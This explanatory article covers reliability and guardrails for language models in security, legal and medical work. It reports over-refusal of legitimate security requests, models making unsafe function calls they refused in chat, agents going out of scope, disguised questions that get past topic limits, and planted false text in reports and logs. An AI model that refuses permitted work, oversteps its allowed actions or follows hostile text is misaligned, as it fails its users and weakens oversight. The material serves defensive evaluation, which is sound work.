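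Many newer commercial models don't have this problem with JSON. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, enforced JSON did not lower the average score of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano. Other formats can still cause problems. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when the software enforced XML. Small models that run on a team's own machines are at greater risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that they may return a wrong answer in a valid format, so the receiving software will accept it.

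None of these studies used threat reports. Copying a CVE identifier from a report takes little reasoning, so a strict format should do little harm. Deciding whether the attackers used that flaw or the report only mentions it takes more reasoning, so it would be sensible to let the model explain its decision in ordinary text before it fills in the fields. A team could test this approach on its own reports.

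### When the report is wrong

All three restrictions depend on the report being correct. If its author blames the wrong group or mistypes a CVE number, a model that sticks to the document will repeat the mistake. An attacker could also publish a false report or alter a real one. If the wrong identifier is a real entry in the catalogue, it will satisfy all three restrictions, because it will be in the retrieved document, on the closed list and in the official database.

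Qian tested this by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence added a flaw that the attackers had not used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included it in its answer 96% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash did so every time. When the sentence contained the wrong attacker's name, the two models used that name in their answers 73% and 96% of the time, respectively. Their confidence was about as high in the false answers as in the true ones. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1 Sol.

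If the task is to extract what a report says, returning the added claim is correct, so these results don't necessarily show that the models misread the reports. Linking the flaw to the attack is a clearer error when the added sentence says the two are unrelated. DeepSeek did this in 27% of the reports and GLM in 4.5%.

Cross-checking does not help if the checker reads the same altered report. Qian found that none of the checks, including one by a separate decision model, reliably exposed the false claims. A second report is better evidence only if its authors examined the attack themselves. If they repeated the first company's claim, the two reports count as one source. A team can sometimes test a claim directly, for example by checking its own logs for the technique described.

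Models can also fail to act on corrections. When Qian added a sentence withdrawing the true finding, GLM dropped the flaw from 76% of its answers, but DeepSeek dropped it from only 34%. DeepSeek was thus much more likely to add a claim than to remove one. A team that stores the extracted identifiers should record which report each came from and when, so it can find and remove them if the publisher later corrects the report.

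## Keeping an assistant to its permitted topics

A program that extracts identifiers from threat reports has one task, but people can ask a chat assistant anything. Suppose a company sets up an assistant to answer questions about its security policies, such as how long a password must be or whom to tell about a lost laptop. If an employee asks for tax advice or a Python script, the company wants the assistant to decline, even if it could give a correct answer.

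### Where the limit can go

The simplest limit is a paragraph in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It takes almost no effort to add and can describe fine distinctions. The model usually follows it but may still answer an unusual or insistent off-topic question.

A classifier in front of the model checks each question and blocks those it classifies as off-topic. The model never receives a blocked question, so no wording in the question can make the model answer it. But the classifier can't catch off-topic material in the model's answer to a permitted question. It may also misclassify a short follow-up such as "and for contractors?" if it checks each message separately.

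A classifier or second model can read the assistant's draft answer and catch it if it strays from the permitted topics. This check makes the user wait longer, and it comes too late if the assistant has already taken an action, such as sending an email.

The fourth place is the set of functions the model may call. A model cannot search a file or send a message by itself, so it writes a request that ordinary software carries out. If the only available function searches the policy documents, the assistant cannot change a firewall rule, whatever anyone persuades it to write. It can still write off-topic text, such as a poem, because this limit applies only to function calls.

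Developers can combine these limits. *guardscope* (2026) describes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that offers checks on the model's input, output and actions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that checks both the question and the answer. Before the model answers, software scores how close the question is in meaning to the retrieved passages, and rejects the question if the average score is below 0.3. It then compares the answer with the same passages and rejects it if the score is below 0.5.

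### On-topic answers can be false

Suppose the company requires passwords of at least 14 characters. If the assistant gives the minimum as 12, its answer is false but on topic, so even a perfect topic check will pass it.

The railway assistant's developers expect their second threshold to also help prevent hallucinations. It may catch an answer unrelated to the retrieved passages, but it may miss a wrong number, because a sentence with "12 characters" is very close in meaning to one with "14 characters". Catching that mistake requires comparing the specific claim with the policy. If an employee asks a security question that the policies do not cover, the topic check passes it because it is on-topic, and the assistant should then abstain.

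### Testing 21 assistants on questions outside their job

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to a stated purpose. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for basic banking questions and one for travel bookings. The published example prompts list what the assistant may and may not do, and give it a set reply for everything else.

Each assistant received three sets of questions in English. The first was 50 in-scope questions that ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. The second was 3,351 short multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law. The third was the same exam questions after another model had disguised them as requests within that assistant's job. The table shows the results for the larger open model from each of six families and for three leading closed models of 2025, all of which now have successors.

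| Model | In-scope questions answered | Direct out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised out-of-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
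| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Most of these models refused the direct questions fairly reliably, but disguised questions got past all the open models except Mistral, which also refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The paper's introduction understates the problem, saying that Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B missed 12% of direct questions and 71% of disguised ones. The paper's table gives an average of 83% for the disguised questions, and 71 is the difference between 83 and 12.

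Smaller models usually did worse. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25% of the direct questions and 2% of the disguised ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, refusing only 8% of the direct questions but 78% of the disguised ones, perhaps because the disguise itself looked suspicious.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did very well, but the problem may not be solved even for leading models. All the disguised questions came from one method, and Lei and colleagues show that another disguise got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer a coding question outside their assigned role. Some of the direct questions may also have been in scope, because each exam question was checked against one randomly chosen assistant and then put to all 21. For example, an assistant that helps patients may have received questions about nutrition.

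The researchers scored whether the models refused, not whether their answers were right, and many of the out-of-scope answers were probably true. In a separate test, five open models got 81% to 85% of the exam questions right in their original form and 67% to 71% when the questions were disguised as banking requests.

Once an assistant has answered one out-of-scope question, it can become more likely to answer others. When Llama 3.3 70B acted as a human resources assistant, it refused 99.6% of direct out-of-scope questions at the start of a conversation. After it had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53% of them. Gemma refused direct questions no less often, but its refusal rate for disguised ones dropped from 74% to 23%. A separate classifier that reads only the newest message would not have this weakness, but it would lack the context needed to judge follow-up questions.

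The wording of the system prompt also made a large difference. With only the opening description of the assistant's role, Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of direct questions. The rate rose to 85% with six of the eight paragraphs and fell to 71% with all eight. The full prompt raised Mistral's refusals of disguised questions from 7% to 77%, but lowered the share of in-scope questions it answered from 91% to 72%.

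### Two reminders after the question

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two instructions after the user's question. One told the model to set aside the preceding text and return to the system prompt. The other told it to restate the question in its shortest form, which tends to remove wording that disguises the request. The full wording of both also required the model to decide explicitly whether to respond before answering. That step may account for part of the improvement, but the researchers did not test it separately.

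| Model | Disguised questions refused: no reminder | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt | In-scope questions answered: no reminder | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 24% | 73% | 97% | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Phi-4 15B | 28% | 75% | 80% | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 76% | 89% | 99% | 73% | 76% | 80% |
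| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 19% | 69% | 74% | 93% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 75% | 73% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% | 71% | 94% | 97% | 82% | 57% |

Reminding the model to return to its system prompt worked very well for Llama and Qwen. Lei and colleagues conclude that such reminders improve refusals without much loss of helpfulness, but Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite stopped answering about 40% of in-scope questions. The same reminder cut the share of in-scope questions that Mistral answered from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. A team that tries a reminder therefore has to test it with in-scope questions in every language its staff use.

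Retraining did worse. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 2,000 questions, half of them paired with a refusal, the model refused 3% of direct out-of-scope questions, down from 60%.

### Classifiers trained on invented questions

A new assistant has no real users yet, so its developers have no off-topic questions to train a classifier on. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) proposed generating the questions with a language model. They used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user's question, half on-topic and half off-topic, and then trained two small models to judge whether a question is on-topic for its system prompt. Because the system prompt is part of the input, developers can reuse either model for a new assistant without retraining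 it.

The better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic questions in 17,201 invented pairs kept out of training, and 99% of the questions it flagged were off-topic. With equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic questions, it therefore wrongly rejected about 1% of the on-topic ones. GPT-4o, given only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions, caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. The classifier took about 0.03 seconds per check on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor.

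Real users ask far more on-topic questions than off-topic ones. If 200 of 10,000 questions are off-topic, a classifier with these error rates blocks 198 of them along with 98 on-topic questions, so about a third of the questions it blocks are on-topic. Chua and colleagues also warn that real questions may differ from the ones GPT-4o generated.

A test at JPMorgan Chase suggests that the difference is large. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built an off-topic classifier for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 real in-scope questions and 250 invented out-of-scope ones, then tested it on 200 real questions that people had labelled, 46 of them out of scope.

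The trained model's accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% that a classifier would get by blocking nothing. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 out-of-scope questions (a miss rate of just over 50%) and blocked about 24 of the 154 legitimate ones (a false rejection rate of about 15%). GPT-5.2, a much larger model that received only instructions, apparently caught about 2 of the 46 and blocked about 12 legitimate questions. Another model wrote those instructions, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with instructions written by a careful person. Even so, the contrast with the GovTech figures suggests that invented test questions are much easier to classify than real ones.

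*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a classifier in commercial use, says that a company can measure these error rates only with examples whose correct labels are known. The share of questions the classifier blocks helps staff choose cases to investigate, the paper says, but doesn't show how many decisions were wrong.

### Legitimate security questions that filters refuse

Topic filters are especially likely to block security questions because defenders have to talk about attacks. An employee who asks the policy assistant what to do after opening a malicious attachment uses some of the same words as someone who wants to create one. Other fields have the same problem. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, gives the example of a citizen who asks about "controlled substances" while trying to understand health benefits.

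Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. They used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include answers that were too general to be useful, and the models date from 2024.

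The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed those mentions from the refused requests and tried them again, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer a request on the second try even if the wording hardly changes.

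Current models still refuse many legitimate requests. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 tasks, each with three separate requests: find and explain a software flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. The researchers classed all the explanations as safe, along with 157 demonstrations that security experts thought would give an attacker little help. This boundary is debatable, since pairs of experts agreed on which side of it a demonstration fell only 82% of the time.

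Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end, explained nearly all the flaws and refused to demonstrate any of them, so it seems to have filtered requests by type. Claude Opus 5.5 was at the high end and, judging by its figures, also refused about half of the requests for an explanation. The three open models refused almost no requests, even those for working attacks.

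The 62% probably overstates how often a user of Opus 5.5 would get no help. In almost every refusal counted, a filter had switched the request to the older Opus 5, and the researchers recorded the switch as a refusal without waiting for the older model's answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to GPT-5.2 for requests that resemble misuse.

Across the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from the providers' filters or such switches, not from the models themselves. An assistant built on one of these models is therefore subject to the provider's topic limits as well as those set by the company that built it. Explaining the purpose of a request does not reliably help. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 answered 53% of the safe requests without any explanation, and between 37% and 51% when the request began with one of four explanations, such as that the user worked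 on a security engineering team.

General tests can miss an assistant's tendency to refuse harmless security requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, refused only 0.23% of harmless requests overall, but cybersecurity was one of the areas where refusals were concentrated.

Providers can check who a user is instead of relying on what the user types. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) verifies users' identities and security work, then loosens the filters for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused.

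Adding filters also increases wrongful refusals. *CivicShield* estimates from earlier publications that its layers together would block 7.8% of legitimate questions if each layer could block a question on its own. The paper proposes letting a single warning raise a question's risk score without blocking it, which the researchers expect to bring the figure below 3%. They have not measured either figure.

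### Limits on what the assistant can do

A model may refuse a request in chat but still carry it out through a function call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' chat replies with their function calls on the same unsafe requests. In the worst case, a model made the call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Testing an assistant only through chat can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

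The policy assistant needs only a read-only search function, so its developer can leave out all others. Restricting an agent that tests a client's network for weaknesses is harder, because the same command may be allowed on one server and forbidden on another. Those limits depend on the client's request, so a fixed list of functions cannot specify them.

A second model can check each function call before it runs, but it needs the user's request to do so. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), professional testers labelled 4,897 function calls by security agents and found 7.7% of them out of scope. Eight models then judged the calls with varying amounts of context. Given only a fixed policy, without the user's request, they caught almost none of the violations.

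A more capable agent won't necessarily stay in scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models tasks that they could complete only by going out of scope, and models of very similar ability differed significantly in how often they did so. *ScopeBench* describes itself as a pilot and its rankings as provisional. Its rates of out-of-scope behavior are also higher than normal work would produce, because real tasks usually have a permitted solution.

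### Hostile text in logs and documents

Security assistants often read material that attackers can write to, such as logs, emails and web pages. Hostile text there can influence the model's answer or which function it calls. A classifier that reads only the user's question cannot detect this text, and a checking model that reads it may be influenced too and approve the result.

Filters built for another purpose offer limited protection. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier that Meta designed to detect harmful content. It caught 85% of a selected set of violations and blocked 9% of legitimate cases. On a benchmark of hostile text aimed at agents, it caught only 54% and blocked 10% of legitimate cases.

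One precaution is to show the checker the user's request and the proposed action but not the document. The checker can then judge whether the action is in scope, but a separate check is needed for whether the document supports the answer. The limit on functions does not depend on either model's judgement, because hostile text cannot make the assistant send an email if the software has no function for sending one.

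## Law and medicine: larger tests of the same remedies

Many of the security tests used small samples, automatic scoring or other models as judges. There are more thorough tests in law and medicine, with questions that experts wrote or approved. In the main legal test, experts also marked every answer by hand.

### Legal research tools with a database behind them

American lawyers search for cases mostly through two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In 2023 and early 2024, both began selling chat tools that use RAG to answer legal questions from the companies' own databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

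In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools in spring 2024. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers, 70 concerned law that differed between courts or had recently changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not select them after seeing the answers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 Turbo, which had to answer from memory.

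An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave a correct answer without a citation. To test the marking, another person marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks, and the two sets of marks agreed on 85% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
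|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

With 202 questions, chance could move the hallucination rates by five or six percentage points either way, so the gap between Lexis and Westlaw is probably real. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But when Magesh and colleagues counted only the questions each system answered, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

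Ask Practical Law AI shows that frequent abstention does not guarantee reliable answers. When it did answer, it was wrong about half the time. It often failed to answer questions about case law because it searches only a collection of practical guides. Its refusals reflected these gaps in the database and did little to remove wrong answers.

Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw hallucinated more than Lexis partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219. If each word carried the same risk of error as in Lexis's answers, about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's would contain a hallucination, so length could explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools. A security team can reduce this risk by asking for short answers, which are also quicker to check.

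### Real cases cited for things they do not say

According to one Westlaw answer about loans obtained by fraud, the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender's receipt of the collateral counts as the return of part of the loan money. The case is real, but the Court held the opposite. It interpreted the property "returned" as the money the bank lost, not the collateral.

This citation would pass a lookup, as would a real CVE identifier attached to the wrong flaw. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still have "hallucination-free" citations, in the narrow sense that the cited case exists.

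A second model that read *Robers* could catch the mistake, but reading the cited case is not always enough. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI which standard applies in abortion cases, it gave the "undue burden" standard and linked to a case that describes it and that no court has overturned. But the standard comes from an older decision, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker with only the linked case would find the answer supported. Security teams face the same problem when a vendor replaces its advice about a flaw but the old notice stays online. The checker also needs to search for later corrections.

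Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model writes its answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as overruled. Such a filter would remove the clue that the claim is unreliable but leave the claim. A threat intelligence system would make the same mistake if it deleted an invalid CVE number but kept the sentence about the flaw. It should remove or flag the whole claim.

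The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis and 20% of those from Westlaw, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's. A single answer could have several causes. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant case but misread it, and in one answer it attributed the defendant's statement to the court. This resembles the main error in Qian's threat intelligence tests, where models confused the flaws used in an attack with those that the report mentioned as background. Better retrieval would do little to prevent either mistake.

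### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism that followed. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. One law firm's knowledge officer gave the Westlaw tool a question from the study, which asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage. The tool correctly answered that she did not dissent, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise.

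The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the researchers tested the tool in late May. The tool answered more of the questions correctly than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated almost twice as often. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the study, gives the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate as more than 34%, slightly above the 33% in the paper.

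LexisNexis objected to the study's definition of hallucination and said that its own analysis had found a much lower rate and that its promise covered only linked citations. That is a fair reading of its promise, because a link to a real case can satisfy it even if the answer misdescribes the case. The Thomson Reuters executive had also been talking mainly about invented cases and statutes when he said "nearly zero". But the study's definition is closer to what lawyers need to know, because a lawyer who relies on *Robers* for the opposite of its holding is not helped by the fact that the case exists.

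Both companies also stood to gain from favorable results. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis used the first version of the study to advertise its lead over Thomson Reuters and repeated its promise of hallucination-free linked citations. Thomson Reuters wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions with the industry. Magesh and colleagues argue for independent tests because audits led by vendors of facial recognition and hiring software had missed serious problems.

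The study has other limits. The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet a hallucination in everyday work. The products have also changed since the tests, and LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution for this reason. The results are good evidence that RAG did not solve the problem in 2024, but they don't measure how the current tools perform. Magesh and colleagues withheld half of their questions from publication so that future tests can use questions newer models are less likely to have seen in training.

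### One false detail in a patient's record

The tools did relatively well on legal questions with a false premise, and Lexis+ AI, the Westlaw tool and GPT-4 often corrected it. Models did much worse when researchers hid a false detail in a description of a patient.

For *Multi-Model Assurance Analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, which physicians validated. Each contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Examples include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. The researchers gave each case to six models in a shorter and a longer version with the same medical content. A model failed if it treated the invented detail as real and elaborated on it.

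The failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the six models. Respan's *Clinical AI Hallucination*, a software vendor's summary, gives an average of 65.9%. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to use only validated medical information, the average fell by about a third, but the models still accepted 44.2% of the false details.

Changing the temperature did not help. Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable token, which makes a model's answers more repeatable. If the most probable answer explains what a high level of "serum neurostatin" means, the model will give that explanation almost every time.

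The results probably differ from those of the legal test partly because of where the falsehood appeared. A legal question about whether a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels is entirely about the false premise, while the invented test in a patient's record is one detail among many true ones, so the model is less likely to flag it. Security logs and incident reports are more like the patient's record in this respect.

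Every case contained a false detail, so the experiment could not measure how often models rejected genuine ones. A model that labelled every unfamiliar test imaginary would have got a perfect score, but it would be dangerous in a hospital, where rare tests and conditions exist. Likewise, a team testing an instruction that makes a security model more likely to question details would need to include unusual but genuine ones, such as an obscure Windows process that belongs on the server, to measure how often the model wrongly rejects them.

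Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a more balanced set of 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They also classified the answers by how much harm each could cause, because a dentist who acts on an invented treatment protocol may injure a patient, while an invented citation mostly wastes time. Security tests could likewise distinguish an invented reference in a report from an invented command that someone runs on a server.

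Newer models have not clearly improved. Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up using the same method found a 65% failure rate for GPT-5, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A larger study by the same group tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts from hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). One of its senior researchers says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that the models can accept a false claim simply because it is written in confident medical language.

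### Six models that did not check one another

Omar and colleagues had six models answer separately and compared their failure rates. Despite "multi-model" in the title, the study did not test cross-checking, because no model saw or judged another's answer.

The results give some reason to doubt that a majority vote among models would have worked. If three models each accepted 66% of the false details and erred independently, the majority would accept 73%. If each model accepted 44%, the rate with the cautionary instruction, the majority would accept 41%, hardly better than one model alone. In practice, the errors would probably overlap because every model reads the same false record.

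A lookup seems more promising for some of these errors. A hospital could check each laboratory test in the record against its own catalogue, which would not include "serum neurostatin". Lookups would work less well for physical signs, which doctors describe in many ways. Similarly, a security team can look up a process name or a CVE identifier, but it needs other evidence to detect a false statement about what the attacker did.

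### Medical systems with a verifier

*Swin-Qwen3* (2026) directly tested a check on the output of a system that writes reports on medical images. The full version has three stages. In the last, a verifier reviews the draft and removes findings it classifies as unsupported. The researchers compared this version with one-stage and two-stage versions. The system's name combines Swin, a model that processes images, with a single language model, Qwen3, so the verifier may be another copy of the model that wrote the draft. If so, the check is closer to self-checking than to cross-checking.

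| Measure | Two stages | Three stages, with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 61.1% | 61.2% |
| Share of true findings reported (clinical recall) | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| F1 for clinical findings | 0.545 | 0.540 |

The verifier did not lower the hallucination rate, and the report lost about 3 of every 100 findings it should have contained. The averages for recall and F1 imply that precision barely rose, from about 40.5% to 40.7%. The verifier therefore seems to have removed true and false findings in almost the same proportion, not much better than deleting findings at random.

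The researchers also report that the version with the verifier won more individual comparisons on one measure of accuracy, by 49 to 16 and 51 to 16 against the two simpler versions. However, its average score on that measure was slightly lower. For a doctor, a missed tumour matters more than a small change in an average. A verifier that reviews security alerts could do similar damage by deleting a true warning, and a team that counted only the false alarms removed would not notice.

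Checks against outside evidence have produced better results. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* describes a research assistant that compares its draft answers with retrieved biomedical data. Its developers wrote ten cases, each containing a conclusion the evidence did not support, and the system corrected all of the unsupported content in most runs. In one case, it rejected a claim that the cancer drug imatinib acts on the protein EGFR, because the evidence supported only other targets, such as ABL1. But the test was small, and because every draft contained an error, it did not measure how often the check would wrongly change a correct answer.

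*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a stricter rule for a system that summarises bedside readings. Software rejects any summary containing a number that it cannot trace to the data in the prompt, so the allowlist changes with each patient. The researchers acknowledge that the rule limits invention but not misinterpretation, a weakness it shares with other allowlists. If the model copies a dangerous heart rate correctly but describes it as normal, the summary passes. The paper also cites an earlier system in which compulsory web searches cut the hallucination rate from about 10% to 3%, but made each response take three to five times as long.

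Outside evidence helps more when the search finds the right documents. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 questions, and a radiologist reviewed the results. The search returned entirely relevant material for only 48 questions. On those, retrieval raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%. The overall averages, 67% without retrieval and 75% with it, imply a rise from about 66% to 70% on the other 56. Imperfect search results still helped a little, whereas in the threat intelligence tests wrong catalogue entries sometimes made answers worse.

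### Changing facts and deliberate deception

These results do not transfer directly to security work, because court decisions and drug data change more slowly than information about attacks. A judgment keeps the same text for decades, and both legal companies run services that show when a later court has overruled it. An attacker can change servers overnight, and the report an analyst retrieves may describe last month's methods. The legal tools hallucinated on at least a sixth of the questions despite having well-maintained databases, so a good collection of threat reports will not make a model reliable by itself. But some security tasks, such as copying a CVE number from a report, are much easier than interpreting case law.

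In security, attackers can also shape what the model reads. Researchers supplied the false details in the medical study, and in a real hospital most would be honest mistakes. An attacker who can write to a log can try several false entries and keep whichever works. If a model accepts each false entry 44% of the time, as the medical models did after the warning, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. An average failure rate on a fixed set of questions therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

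Opposing lawyers help to expose errors in court because they have a strong reason to tell the judge when the other side cites a case that does not exist. Several lawyers have been reprimanded after submitting cases that a model invented. An attacker who gets a false entry past a security model, by contrast, gains by keeping quiet, so the security team has to look for these failures itself. It can, for example, plant harmless false entries in its own logs and count how many reach the final report. Planting some unusual but genuine entries as well would show how many true findings the checks remove.
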